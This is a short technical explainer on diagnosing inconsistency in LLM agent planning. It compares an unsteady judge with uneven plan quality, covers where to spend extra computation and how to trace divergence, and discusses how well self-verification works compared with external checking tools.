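| Pattern | Same plan judged again | New plans, averaged verdicts | Approved plans that work | Where to spend extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady judge | 25% | 3% | 85% | More verdicts per plan |
| Uneven plans | 2% | 35% | 90% | More plans |
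| Unsteady judge and uneven plans | 25% | 35% | 65% | More verdicts, then more plans |
| Steady but wrong | 2% | 3% | 50% | New information or a different checker |

When the plans are similar in quality but the judge's verdicts vary, the agent gains little from writing more plans, but taking the majority of several verdicts would make its decisions more stable. When the plans vary in quality and the judge is consistent and accurate, each extra plan is another chance to find a good one. If both vary, the developer should make the judge more consistent first, because extra plans give an inconsistent judge more chances to approve a bad one.

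If both tests give steady results but full runs still produce different outcomes, the cause is probably a tool result or an earlier step. To find out which, the developer can rerun the agent with recorded search results and then with live ones. The developer can also restart it several times from different saved points to see where the outcomes begin to diverge.

Neither more repetition nor just telling the planner to check its work will help if it is consistently wrong. Wiedmann and colleagues found that instructions to verify answers had the smallest effect of the five settings they varied. Without a checking tool, about three-quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. With a tool that scored answers against the correct solution, both models tested scored higher on every task. Few real agents can have such a tool, but a trip planner could at least look up the meeting time in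 the traveller's calendar instead of rereading its own notes.
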